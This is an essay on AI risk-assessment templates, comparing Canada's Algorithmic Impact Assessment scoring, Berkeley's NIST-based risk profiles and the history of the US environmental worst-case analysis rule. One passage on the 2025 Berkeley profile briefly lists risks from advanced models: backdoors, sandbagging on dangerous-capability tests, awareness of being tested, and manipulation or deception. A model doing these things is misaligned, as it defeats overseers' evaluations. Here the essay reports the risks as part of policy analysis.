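Another of the form's rules would make both problems worse. An assessor who doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. Assessors may often not know the answer to a question about catastrophes, and this would count as no risk. The section would then raise the maximum score without raising the system's own score.

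### Three ways to repair the score

Reweighting alone can't fix both problems. To raise the laboratory system to level 3, the catastrophe section would have to be worth 136 points. The laboratory system would then score 156 out of 305, or 51%, but the visa system would score only 88 out of 305, or 29%. The drafters could instead keep the total at 169 by making every existing question worth slightly less, but the visa system would still score 49%. They could take the ten points only from questions on which the visa system scored zero, but this would lower the scores of other systems that had earned those points.

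Keeping the thresholds at their current point values helps more. Level 3 now starts at 87 points. If the Secretariat kept that number after adding the new section, the visa system, with 88 points, would stay at level 3 however many points the section was worth. The drafters could then make the section worth 67 points, which would raise the laboratory system to 87 points and level 3.

A gate question, which sends a system to a separate assessment, solves both problems without changing the points. An example is "Could an error in the system, or its misuse or theft, contribute to many deaths?"

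| Design | Visa system | Laboratory system |
|---|---|---|
| Current form | 88/169 = 52%, level 3 | 20/169 = 12%, level 1 |
| Ten points added | 88/179 = 49%, level 2 | 30/179 = 17%, level 1 |
| 136 points added | 88/305 = 29%, level 2 | 156/305 = 51%, level 3 |
| 67 points added, thresholds fixed in points | 88 points, level 3 | 87 points, level 3 |
| Gate question | 52%, level 3 | 12%, level 1, plus a separate assessment |

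The gate question also leads to more suitable safeguards. At level 3, the laboratory system would get a contingency plan and at least one expert reviewer. The Secretariat's examples of relevant expertise include machine learning, statistics, privacy and ethics, but not the handling of pathogens. A separate assessment, which the visa team would not have to see, could require a biosafety specialist.

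The form already refers departments to other assessments. For example, if a system uses personal information, the form asks whether the department will carry out a privacy impact assessment. That question is in the mitigation part, where answers can earn points, so it isn't quite a gate question, but departments are used to being referred to other assessments.

A gate question makes the second assessment depend on one answer, and a project team that wants to avoid extra work has a reason to answer "no". At level 1, no peer reviewer would check. The Secretariat could require the team to publish a short explanation of its answer and have someone outside the project read it. It should also reverse the current rule for unknown answers, so that "don't know" triggers the second assessment. Someone would have to write that assessment, which is a much bigger job than adding a line to the form.

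### How the form has grown

The questionnaire has nearly doubled in length, even though it has no questions about catastrophic risk. An early version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions and an estimated completion time of 35 minutes. Version 0.10.0 of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had about 80 questions and an estimate of "at least 35 minutes". The current form has 106 questions. In 2023 the Secretariat added questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities. In 2025 it added detail about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more space for explanations.

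In *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Noel Corriveau, then a special adviser at the Secretariat, called scoring the project's greatest challenge. The Secretariat had tried two scoring systems and considered neither optimal. The early form kept five separate scores, for impact on individuals and businesses, impact on government, data management, procedural fairness and complexity. Under that design, a sixth score for catastrophes would have left the other five unchanged, although the form still had to convert the scores into a single level.

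Two officials at the Secretariat told Kaye that it now sets a question's points by judging its importance relative to the others, and that it has adjusted the scoring as it added questions. It could therefore adjust the scoring to compensate for a catastrophe section, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether the new weights were reasonable. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises a model with a "raw impact score" and a "mitigation score", the terms Canada uses, because the model gives some questions a wider range of points than others without explaining why. It also objects that the scoring gives disability too much weight compared with other vulnerabilities, which suggests that present harms can compete with one another for points too.

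The Government of Canada's description of the previous version shows how the latest revision changed the balance.

| Section | Previous points | Previous share | Current points | Current share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Project | 27 | 21% | 22 | 13% |
| System | 0 | 0% | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 6 | 5% | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 7 | 6% | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 42 | 33% | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 44 | 35% | 55 | 33% |
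| Total | 126 | 100% | 169 | 100% |

The impact section gained ten points, but its share of the total fell slightly because the system and algorithm sections gained a combined 26. This is a small example of one group of questions diluting another. It isn't a clear loss for present harms, because one of the new algorithm questions is about whether the system uses data that could stand in for race, sex or another protected characteristic.

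The revision also raised the point thresholds. Level 3 now starts at 87 points instead of 65. These figures don't show whether any system's level fell, because a system may earn points on the new questions. Rescoring the published forms would show whether any did, and researchers can get the tool's code under an open-source licence.

### What the completed forms are like

Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, said the assessments had improved in the five years since the process began, though their quality still varied. The form grew over the same period, so the extra questions evidently didn't prevent improvement. But Deshaies helps run the process, and the people doing the assessments also changed. IT departments often handled the early ones, while some later ones also involved lawyers and specialists in the relevant field.

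*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* is less positive about the completed form it examines, which covers a tool that assesses employee reviews. It finds little discussion of why the system might cause harm, and criticises yes-or-no questions that seem subjective and leave no room to elaborate. The 2025 revision gives departments more room to explain their answers, but the pasted answers on the benefits form suggest they may not use it well.

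Some completed assessments have been useful to outsiders. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, told Kaye he was surprised to find a detailed analysis by gender and age published with one. It helped lawyers learn that travel history and country of origin affected how the system sorted applicants.

Researchers have few completed forms to study. Research Money's early article *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board itself. Kaye counted 22 by August 2024. By contrast, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed 409 systems in the federal AI register released in November 2025. Comparing these counts doesn't give a compliance rate, because the register includes systems still in development and many internal tools that may not need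 an assessment.

Nearly half of the 22 forms came from the immigration department. Rescoring the forms would show which of those systems a catastrophe section would move to a lower level, but it would be weak evidence of how often that would happen across the government.

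## The Berkeley proposal to add catastrophic-risk factors to one assessment

Canada's scoring problem arises because every answer feeds into one total. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an assessment that covers present harms and catastrophic risks together but doesn't use points. Their paper, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), contains draft text for an AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then preparing. They revised the paper in 2023, after NIST had published the framework.

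NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify risks in context), measure (test and track them) and manage (decide what to do about them).

The framework produces no total score, so a new item can't lower a system's percentage. But assessors could still spend less time on present harms or treat them as a lower priority.

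The summary of NIST's framework already describes AI risks as long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, and systemic or localised. But according to Barrett and colleagues, NIST treated catastrophic risk as a challenge for the field and gave organisations no detailed guidance on it. Their draft was meant to supply that guidance.

### What the draft text added

Barrett and colleagues start the draft by asking assessors to look beyond the organisation to individuals, groups and society as a whole. A company that assesses risk for its own purposes may think mainly about its revenue, reputation and legal liability. The broader view helps with present harms as well as catastrophes. For instance, the people a hiring tool wrongly rejects are rarely customers of the company that built it.

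The team also tells assessors not to ignore a scenario just because it is extreme or cannot be measured. This works against the tendency Watkins and colleagues described to choose impacts that are easy to measure. An assessor could write, without inventing a probability, that many hospitals may come to depend on one model and that nobody knows how often it would fail in all of them at once. The instruction also applies to some present harms that are hard to quantify, such as the humiliation of being falsely accused of fraud.

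For severity, the draft uses a five-step scale from SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing risks to information systems.

| Step | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible |
| Low | Limited |
| Moderate | Serious |
| High | Severe or catastrophic |
| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects |

The scale covers catastrophes, but its top rating has the same limit as the five-by-five grid's. SP 800-30 counts loss of life as a severe or catastrophic effect, so accidents with very different death tolls could both be rated "very high".

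The more important addition is the set of risk factors, which Barrett and colleagues describe as features that could let a system cause a catastrophe even if each use of it looks harmless. One is the potential for correlated failures, in which many copies of a system go wrong at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software to rank emergency patients, and the software in each hospital fails on 1% of days. If the hospitals use unrelated products, about ten fail on a typical day, and the chance that all 1,000 fail together is practically zero. If they all use one model with one flaw, all 1,000 could fail together on 1% of days. The average is ten failures a day in both cases, so an assessor who records only the average would see no difference.

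Another factor is the potential for many unintended uses. The developer of a benefits model knows roughly what officers will do with it, whereas the developer of a general-purpose language model can't list everything that millions of users might try. Even if only a small proportion of those uses are harmful, they could add up to a large number or include one very damaging use.

The draft also covers mis-specified goals, where a system pursues a poor substitute for what people want. For example, a hospital scheduling system told to minimise average waiting time might postpone the patients with the most complicated conditions. In one hospital, this is a present harm that a doctor may notice and correct. If the same system schedules patients for a whole country, many people could die before anyone understands the pattern.

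### Bias as a route to catastrophe

The list of catastrophic-risk factors also includes bias that is correlated across a population. The reasoning is the same as for the hospital software. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. A qualified person who applies to all ten has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the same model, and so wrongly reject the same people, that chance rises to 20%.

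Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so nobody can see the difference by examining a single employer. The people shut out may also mostly belong to one ethnic group or share a disability. To find out, an assessor has to test the model for bias and learn how widely employers use it. For this item at least, answering the catastrophic-risk question involves investigating discrimination.

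Alongside the new factors, Barrett and colleagues included guidance on identifying and reducing harms to human rights. An assessor following the whole draft would therefore have to consider discrimination whether or not it could become catastrophic.

The Berkeley team later argued for the connection more directly in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). They point out that harms to individuals can accumulate until they are severe for society, and that catastrophes often fall hardest on disadvantaged people, so preventing them can also prevent unfair outcomes. This is a good reason for someone who cares about fairness to care about catastrophes, but it doesn't establish whether an assessor with only a week will examine both properly.

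The idea of correlated bias also puts more weight on large-scale discrimination. A biased tool used only by one town's housing office could ruin several families' lives without being a plausible route to catastrophe. The human rights guidance would cover it. But if managers came to regard the catastrophic-risk factors as the serious part of the assessment, they might take discrimination seriously only when it was widespread, and some victims would then get less attention than before, even though the assessment still covered bias.

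### How the team tried to limit the work

Barrett and colleagues expected the extra guidance to take organisations time. They relied partly on triage, a quick initial look to decide which systems need deeper analysis. They also used the burden on users as a criterion when choosing what guidance to recommend.

An analyst triaging the Canadian benefits model would quickly set aside most of the new factors. Correlated bias would take longer to consider, because one department uses the model for claims across the country and a single flaw could affect everyone with a similar work history. The analyst might still decide against a deeper study, but would have spent the extra minutes on a present harm.

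The team's planned user testing could have provided direct evidence about dilution, but none of the paper's questions for reviewers is about how the new items affect answers about other harms. A reviewer could truthfully call the guidance clear and affordable after spending half as much time as usual on discrimination. The paper also reports no test results.

Asking reviewers which parts of the assessment they had shortened would have helped, and a comparison group working without the new factors would have helped more. Triage and the cost criterion are sensible precautions, but without such a group, nobody has measured their effect on present harms.

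### The later Berkeley profiles

NIST uses "profile" to mean an adaptation of the framework to a particular sector or kind of AI. Berkeley released its first profile for general-purpose models in 2023. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls the 2025 profile the first annual update. CITRIS is a University of California research institute that contributed to that profile.

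The 2025 profile has a much narrower audience than the original proposal. Barrett and colleagues wrote it mainly for developers of the largest and most capable general-purpose models. They exclude small, single-purpose systems and expect minimal burden on companies that build an application on somebody else's model. A benefits department with its own random forest would never see the questions, so it would spend no time on them. But the profile also wouldn't cover a dangerous specialised system such as the one Transport Canada uses to screen air cargo.

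Within that narrower group, the assessment remains integrated. The team lists six factors that could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm:

- correlated bias and discrimination
- damage to public trust or democratic processes
- correlated failures of robustness
- misuse with a high impact, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a capability to manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways
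- loss of understanding and control of a system in the real world

Discrimination comes first on this list but is less prominent in the steps that Barrett and colleagues call the minimum for anyone using the profile. The table compares some steps inside and outside that minimum, using the framework's labels.

| Step | Part of the minimum? |
|---|---|
| Identify foreseeable impacts, including on fundamental rights (Map 1.1) | Yes |
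| Identify possible severe or catastrophic impacts (Map 5.1) | Yes |
| Search for dangerous capabilities with adversarial testing (Measure 1.1) | Yes |
| Evaluate safety, reliability and robustness (Measure 2.5 and 2.6) | No |
| Evaluate privacy (Measure 2.10) | No |
| Evaluate fairness and bias (Measure 2.11) | No |

A developer that followed only the minimum would have to consider whether its model could discriminate, but wouldn't have to do the fairness evaluation. The minimum does require testing for dangerous capabilities. Adversarial testers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, may also find bias, but a few striking examples can't replace comparing how a model treats thousands of similar people.

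The Berkeley team chose a minimum set of steps, which NIST's framework does not do, and left the fairness evaluation out of it. This is a modest sign that the profile dilutes attention to present harms by giving them less weight. But the minimum also leaves out the evaluations of safety and reliability, so the team did not single out present harms for exclusion, and the profile still includes guidance on fairness for developers who go beyond the minimum.

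The omission would matter more if the guidance became law. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, members of the team call for "rights-respecting and safety-related standards" that developers of these models must follow and regulators can enforce. If lawmakers copied only the minimum steps, fairness testing would remain optional. They could avoid this by adding Measure 2.11 to the list, though this would mean more work for a small number of large companies.

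Time pressure could dilute attention to present harms even when developers intend to assess every risk. Organisations following Measure 1.1 of the NIST framework start by measuring the most significant risks. That order is sensible, but a team that runs out of time will neglect the risks at the bottom. A possible weapons capability is likely to rank near the top, and bias that causes moderate harm may rank well below it. Berkeley's factors add more risks that could rank near the top. A developer could address this by reserving staff or testing time for bias before ranking the risks.

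The minimum steps also include setting limits on acceptable risk in advance. As an example, Barrett and colleagues cite NIST's own rule that development and deployment should cease safely when the risk is unacceptable, such as when "severe harms are actually occurring" or catastrophic risks are present. This rule gives present harms the same weight as catastrophes, so a developer that finds its model is already causing severe discrimination has as much reason to stop as one that finds its model can help build a weapon.

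Most of the risk material that the team added in 2025 concerns advanced AI. The team expanded its discussion of manipulation, backdoors that developers may be unable to remove, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its dangerous capabilities, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which could include whether someone is testing it. Disruption to jobs was the only item on the team's list of expanded risks that is mainly a social harm. The list isn't evidence that the guidance on discrimination shrank, since the team could lengthen one section without cutting another.

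In a separate document accompanying the 2025 profile, the team retrospectively tested the guidance on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Such a test can show where the guidance is vague or impractical, but testers would also need to try a version without the catastrophic-risk factors to find out whether those factors dilute attention to present harms.

Berkeley has since extended the approach to AI agents, which can make decisions and act on their own. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a 67-page profile for agents, published that February. A developer whose general-purpose model powers an agent could now use both Berkeley profiles and the NIST framework, which is a heavier burden than the few factors proposed in 2022.

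### What NIST adopted

NIST published its own generative AI profile on 26 July 2024. The profile lists twelve risks, including harmful bias, loss of data privacy, environmental damage, and access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list is alphabetical, so its order, with weapons first and bias sixth, does not indicate priority. NIST puts bias under the same heading as homogenisation, the tendency of models to produce overly uniform results, which is close to Berkeley's concern about correlated bias.

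NIST's list of twelve risks includes both weapons and discrimination, which shows that a government body can cover both in one document. The list isn't evidence that NIST got the idea from Berkeley. Barrett and colleagues describe their work as separate from NIST's, though they hoped to inform it, and they later added actions from NIST's profile to their own. The list also doesn't show how much time companies spend on each risk.

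NIST is still producing profiles. Its project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, where correlated failures are an obvious concern. NIST is also revising the original framework, according to the page.

### The instruction to remove diversity language

The revision originated in the White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, the plan directed the institute to eliminate the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST says the new version is in progress. Its *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on 30 September 2026, uses a new name for AI in general but still lists the framework under its old name.

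Taken literally, the instruction would affect the framework's Govern 3 category, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in managing AI risks. Fairness and bias are covered separately in Measure 2.11, so NIST could delete the diversity language without changing that item. It could also interpret the instruction more broadly and weaken the guidance on discrimination. Even a narrow edit might persuade some companies that the government no longer wants them to look for bias.

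The plan gives no sign that the catastrophic-risk items prompted these deletions. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, a report from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the plan also calls for government contractors' AI to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". That is an objection to the content of diversity policies, and an administration with that objection could have ordered the same deletions from a framework that never mentioned catastrophic risk.

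Officials ordered the removal of misinformation along with diversity and climate change, which also suggests that they were not clearing space for severe risks. In the 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues use large-scale manipulation through AI-generated misinformation as an example of harm to a whole society, so officials making room for severe risks would have had a reason to keep the subject.

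This makes future evidence about the framework easy to misread. Suppose researchers find in 2027 that American companies write less about discrimination in their assessments than they did in 2022. Between those dates, Berkeley and NIST introduced catastrophic-risk items and the White House issued its instruction, so a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate dilution from the effect of the instruction.

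Comparing companies that use the Berkeley profile with similar companies that never used any catastrophic-risk guidance would help show whether the added items reduce discussion of bias. If the average discussion fell from 12 pages to eight in the first group and from ten to six in the second, that would suggest something other than the added items was responsible. If the second group stayed at ten pages, the added items would be a more plausible cause. However, companies choose whether to use the profile, and those worried about weapons may differ from the rest in other ways. A decline that began only after July 2025 would fit the political explanation better.

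The two causes could overlap. The NIST slides show that the same Action Plan asks the institute to build and maintain evaluations of AI related to national security. If NIST moved staff from bias research to those evaluations, work on a severe risk would have displaced work on a present harm. But the White House's priorities would have caused that loss of attention, and removing the catastrophic-risk factors from companies' assessments wouldn't bring the staff back. To connect the loss to those factors, a researcher would need budget papers or internal records in which officials cited the factors as the reason for doing less about bias.

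## The worst-case rule in United States environmental assessments

The Berkeley guidance is voluntary, so an organisation can skip the catastrophic-risk factors if they are too much work. US federal agencies once had to answer a comparable question. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that could significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the act, told agencies to include in some of these statements an analysis of the worst consequences a project could have. It withdrew the requirement in 1986, partly because it believed the work had diluted the assessments by diverting agencies from their purpose.

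### What the 1978 rule required

The rule, reprinted in the notice that withdrew it (Federal Register, 1986), applied when an agency lacked information about a significant harm. The agency first had to disclose the gap. If the missing information was essential to choosing between alternatives, the agency had to obtain it unless the cost was "exorbitant". If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to include "a worst case analysis" and indicate how likely the worst case was.

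The Council's 1981 guidance gave the example of a cooling facility that draws in young fish. An agency that didn't know how many fish were at risk would have to consider the loss of the whole fishery. In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), a herbicide case, the Ninth Circuit quoted another part of the guidance, the Council's request that agencies also cover more likely events with less drastic effects.

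Yost (1983), the Council's former general counsel, who led the drafting, explains the purpose of the rule in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*. He points out that nobody would build a nuclear plant with a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, so the hard decisions concern disasters that are improbable but possible. Nuclear plants had a good safety record, he notes, but people still wouldn't put one in the middle of San Francisco, because of what could happen.

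*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989), a critical history by a lawyer who had worked at the Environmental Protection Agency, describes the first appeals court decision to interpret the rule. The Army Corps of Engineers was considering a deepwater port in Galveston Bay, Texas, and the court told it to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo of oil. The probability was very low, but all parties agreed that such a loss could occur.

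But the rule applied whenever information was missing, whatever the size of the possible harm. Many of the worst cases that agencies had to consider were much smaller than a supertanker spill, and some involved harms that nearby residents said they were already suffering.

### Spraying herbicides in Oregon

The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, sprayed herbicides on Oregon forests to kill plants that competed with young conifers. In 1983 it planned to spray 6,000 to 7,000 acres around Eugene. The trial ruling, *Save Our Ecosystems v. Watt* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 1983), describes the bureau's worst-case analysis.

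For each herbicide, the bureau took the highest dose at which tests had found no toxic effect. It then estimated the most that a worker or a nearby resident might absorb if everyone followed the labels and regulations. The estimated exposure was below the "no effect" dose, so the bureau concluded there was no hazard to health. However, it admitted that nobody had shown the "no effect" doses to be safe with respect to cancer or genetic mutation.

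Judge Belloni ruled that the bureau had described the probable consequences of spraying instead of the worst possible ones. The bureau first had to assume, for the sake of the analysis, that the herbicides caused cancer, and discuss people's exposure on that assumption. It then had to use all the evidence to judge how likely the assumption was to be true, and could explain in detail why it thought cancer extremely unlikely. The bureau protested that any projection would be fantasy without data linking doses to cancer. Belloni answered that some credible scientists believed these herbicides could start a cancer at any dose.

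The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with him. It also ruled on a similar Forest Service programme. Soon after the Forest Service began spraying in 1979, people in the Five Rivers Valley reported miscarriages, birth defects and other illnesses. The agency did no research of its own into the reports and concluded that the herbicides would have no significant effect. The appeals court stopped all spraying under both programmes until the agencies complied with the law.

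The reports from Five Rivers didn't prove that the herbicides were responsible. Still, the case fits poorly with the view that worst-case questions distract from present harms. The residents worried mainly about their health, and the ruling made the agencies examine, as a worst case, the same kind of harm that residents said was already happening.

In March 1984, Judge Burns of the U.S. District Court prohibited herbicide use by the Forest Service in its Pacific Northwest region, and by the Bureau of Land Management in Oregon, until the agencies completed a worst-case analysis. The Forest Service suspended spraying in California the same year. The Ninth Circuit's *Salmon River Concerned Citizens v. Robertson* attributes the suspension to two of the court's earlier rulings on worst-case analysis.

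### Three complaints about the rule

When the Council proposed changing the rule (Federal Register, 1985), its first objection was that worst-case analysis had no limit, because "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another misfortune.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Ban on Spraying Herbicides in State’s Forests* (1989), in the worst-case scenario of the Forest Service's study for California, a helicopter accidentally sprayed a person, who then drank tainted water, ate tainted food and walked through sprayed land. The rule set no limit on such assumptions, so an analyst could make the scenario worse by supposing that the person was a child or already ill.

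In 1983 the Council had proposed limiting the rule by having agencies ignore extremely improbable effects. Yost objected that this would defeat the purpose of a rule about improbable disasters and would have excluded the Galveston spill. The Council withdrew the proposal in February 1984, but both sides accepted that there had to be some limit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (1984), from an earlier herbicide case, quotes the opposing environmental group as admitting that agencies need not discuss remote or frivolous effects.

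The second complaint was that no accepted method existed. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studied how people perceive risk, told the Council that the rule had no visible link to the disciplines that study uncertainty. He wrote that it was therefore unsurprising "that no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

*Oregon Environmental Council v. Kunzman* (1985), a case about using pesticides against gypsy moths, gave his comment some support. The Department of Agriculture had put its worst-case analysis in an appendix to its environmental statement. Judge Redden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon found that the appendix contained all the necessary information but was too technical for its readers. A government witness, the chairman of Harvard's physics department, couldn't work out the precise meaning of one passage in court, though he thought he could probably do so in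 15 minutes.

Agencies did learn to write analyses that judges would accept. Masterman reports that an appeals court found the gypsy moth analysis readable enough in 1987. In *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng* (1988), the Ninth Circuit approved the Bureau of Land Management's worst-case analysis for a weed control programme. Slovic's remark was therefore an exaggeration as a description of legal practice. But a court decides whether an agency has met its legal duty, which is a lower standard than agreement among scientists on how to do the analysis.

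The third complaint was that the rule diverted agencies' effort. The Council wrote in the Federal Register that agencies were having to spend "substantial time and resources" on analyses that decision-makers didn't find useful. The U.S. Department of Justice had made the same argument to the Supreme Court in 1984, saying that agencies' time is limited. By the department's account, the environmental group replied that the work would take little effort, because the agency only had to list the possible effects.

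Masterman went further and predicted that if the courts kept the requirement, agencies would use up their resources on worst-case analyses that could survive a lawsuit and neglect other techniques such as risk analysis. Masterman also expected agencies to give less weight to the environment in their decisions, because officials could reasonably disregard an impact statement full of guesswork.

Masterman's second prediction is that an official who finds the worst case absurd might take the whole document less seriously, even if the assessor examined every ordinary harm as carefully as before. An AI assessment with an implausible section on extinction could have the same problem. Masterman gives no example of an official who reacted this way.

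### Whether anyone measured the diversion

The Council consulted the public twice, first with five open questions and then with a draft of the new rule. The Federal Register notices of 1985 and 1986 list who responded.

| Sender | Response to the questions | Response to the draft |
|---|---:|---:|
| Business and industry | 68 | 81 |
| Public interest groups | 33 | 30 |
| Private citizens | 19 | 39 |
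| Federal agencies | 23 | 15 |
| State governments | 16 | 14 |
| Local governments | none listed | 4 |
| Members of Congress and other legislative interests | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 161 | 184 |

In the first round, most respondents saw problems with worst-case analysis. In the second, most favoured changing the rule, though a minority strongly opposed the change. Businesses sent the most responses in both rounds (42% and then 44%), but the notices don't break down opinions by group.

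Tutchton (1989), a critic of the change, argues in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* that the rule was withdrawn because it protected the environment too well. In this account, agencies disliked having to admit what their favourite projects might do, and most or all of the complaints came from supporters of development. That is plausible, given how much spraying the rule had stopped. But Tutchton infers the motive from who benefited, and did most of the research while working for an environmental group's legal fund. The table doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

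A count of opinions can't establish that diversion happened, and the Council's notices contain no staff hours, costs or comparison of statements with and without a worst-case analysis. The officials who complained of wasted time may have been right, since they had done the work, but they also had a reason to want the requirement gone.

The rule's defenders had better figures, though these measured how often the rule applied rather than how much time agencies spent complying with it. Yost counted 1,033 environmental statements filed in 1981. Because agencies file drafts and final versions separately, these covered fewer than 500 projects, and only a small proportion of those projects lacked the kind of information whose absence triggered the rule. Courts published fewer than five decisions about the rule in its first four years. These numbers suggest that few agencies had to do a worst-case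 analysis, but Yost was writing before the rulings of 1984, which gave every agency a reason to be more thorough.

The gypsy moth statement is a rare case in which the main text and the worst-case analysis can be compared. In his District of Oregon ruling, Judge Redden cites 78 numbered pages of main text and a worst-case appendix of at least 133 pages. He still found the main text adequate, including its discussion of alternatives to chemical spraying. The appendix also covered people whom an ordinary assessment might overlook, such as children, people unusually sensitive to chemicals and people who ate sprayed vegetables. So even if writing the appendix took time away from present harms, part of that time was still spent on them.

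The remedy in this case points to a different kind of dilution, in which even a short question can draw effort away from others because the penalty for answering it badly is larger. Only the appendix failed, but because of it Redden banned four pesticides, immediately in Oregon and from January 1986 in the rest of the country. An agency's lawyer who read that ruling would have wanted any spare staff time to go into the worst-case analysis, even if the main text needed it more.

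Researchers could still test whether worst-case analyses diverted attention from ordinary harms by comparing coverage of those harms in old impact statements that included such an analysis and in statements on similar projects that did not.

### The 1986 replacement

The Council still required agencies to disclose missing information and to obtain it when it was essential and affordable. For agencies that couldn't obtain it, the Council replaced the worst-case analysis with a requirement to state that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the likely effects using generally accepted scientific methods.

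The new text in the Federal Register still defines "reasonably foreseeable" effects to include those with catastrophic consequences "even if their probability of occurrence is low". The analysis of these effects must be based on credible scientific evidence, must not rest on pure conjecture, and must fall within the "rule of reason", which judges use to keep impact statements within sensible bounds.

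The Council defined "credible" loosely, as "capable of being believed", and declined to prescribe a method. It expected that literature reviews and peer review would often be enough. Agencies also had to report responsible opposing views, so they couldn't rely only on scientists who agreed with them.

The herbicide case helps show how much the new rule changed. The Council's 1985 proposal used the case as an example of forced guesswork, citing the bureau's contention that no credible data linked the herbicides to cancer. Judge Belloni, however, had found that credible scientists did suspect a link. Under the new rule, the bureau would probably still have had to report those scientists' view, but it would no longer have had to start by assuming they were right.

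That difference matters most for hazards that nobody has studied. The old rule required an agency to imagine the harm an untested chemical might do and say how likely it was. Under the new rule, an agency could state that the information was missing, find little evidence to summarise and end its analysis there. The Council also dropped the requirement to state a probability, although it encouraged agencies to give one when they had reliable data.

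Defenders of the worst-case rule told the Council that the change would weaken environmental protection, and some suspected that agencies were resisting the analysis because they didn't want to admit the harm their programmes might do. The Council replied that it considered the analysis flawed but had never thought it impossible, and that the new rule contained no loophole. It called the new approach "less sensational" and more professional. In 1985, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people, it had argued that the change would do more to prevent such disasters because agencies would concentrate on foreseeable effects, but it gave no evidence for this.

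Outside commentators held varying views of the amendment. Tutchton thought it largely changed the wording, and urged the courts to read the old duties into the new text. Weiss (1988), in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, supported the amendment but doubted that it would change how agencies wrote their statements without further reform.

One exchange in the 1986 notice closely resembles the present dispute about AI. A commenter wanted the rule to name harms that were likely but small, or chronic, as well as unlikely catastrophes. The Council declined, reasoning that an agency probably isn't missing information about a highly probable harm, so the ordinary part of the statement would cover it.

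This answer works well for something like traffic noise, but less well for chronic harms that are hard to detect, such as those from years of exposure to a low dose of a chemical. A benefits department may likewise be sure that its system wrongly refuses some people without knowing how many, or who they are. The replacement rule's general wording did cover such uncertain harms if they were significant and reasonably foreseeable, but it explicitly mentioned catastrophes and not chronic harms. The Council also withdrew its 1981 guidance, including the passage that asked agencies to consider more likely and less drastic events. In this respect, the old worst-case rule protected attention to ordinary harms better than its replacement did.

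### The Supreme Court and the Exxon Valdez

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses after 1986 because it believed the rule had only written down what earlier court decisions already required. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

The case concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State, large enough for 8,200 skiers at a time, near the winter range of the state's largest migratory deer herd. The Forest Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department thought it could shrink by more than half. The Ninth Circuit had told the Forest Service to prepare a worst-case analysis if it couldn't get better information.

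According to the Supreme Court, the act requires agencies to describe uncertain harms but doesn't require a worst-case analysis. The justices accepted the Council's explanation that the old rule had distorted decisions by overemphasising "highly speculative harms", and that the new one would direct discussion to the consequences of greatest concern. As evidence, they reprinted the Council's own account of the complaints. They were deciding whether the Council, to which courts owe deference, had a good reason to change its mind, so they didn't need to determine whether agencies had neglected anything. The ruling therefore carries legal authority but adds no new evidence about whether the old rule diverted agencies' attention.

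On 24 March 1989, while the justices were preparing the opinion they issued on 1 May, the supertanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled more than ten million gallons of crude oil. Tutchton regards the spill as proof that agencies need worst-case analysis, and cites Exxon's statement that about 9,000 tankers had passed safely through the sound before the accident.

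Exxon's figure illustrates how a remote risk becomes likely with repetition. If each voyage has a 1 in 9,000 chance of a major spill, an assessor looking at a single voyage could reasonably call the risk remote. Over 9,000 voyages, the chance of at least one major spill is about 63%. The same issue arises with an AI system that makes millions of decisions, so a template question about "the likelihood of failure" should specify the period and the number of uses.

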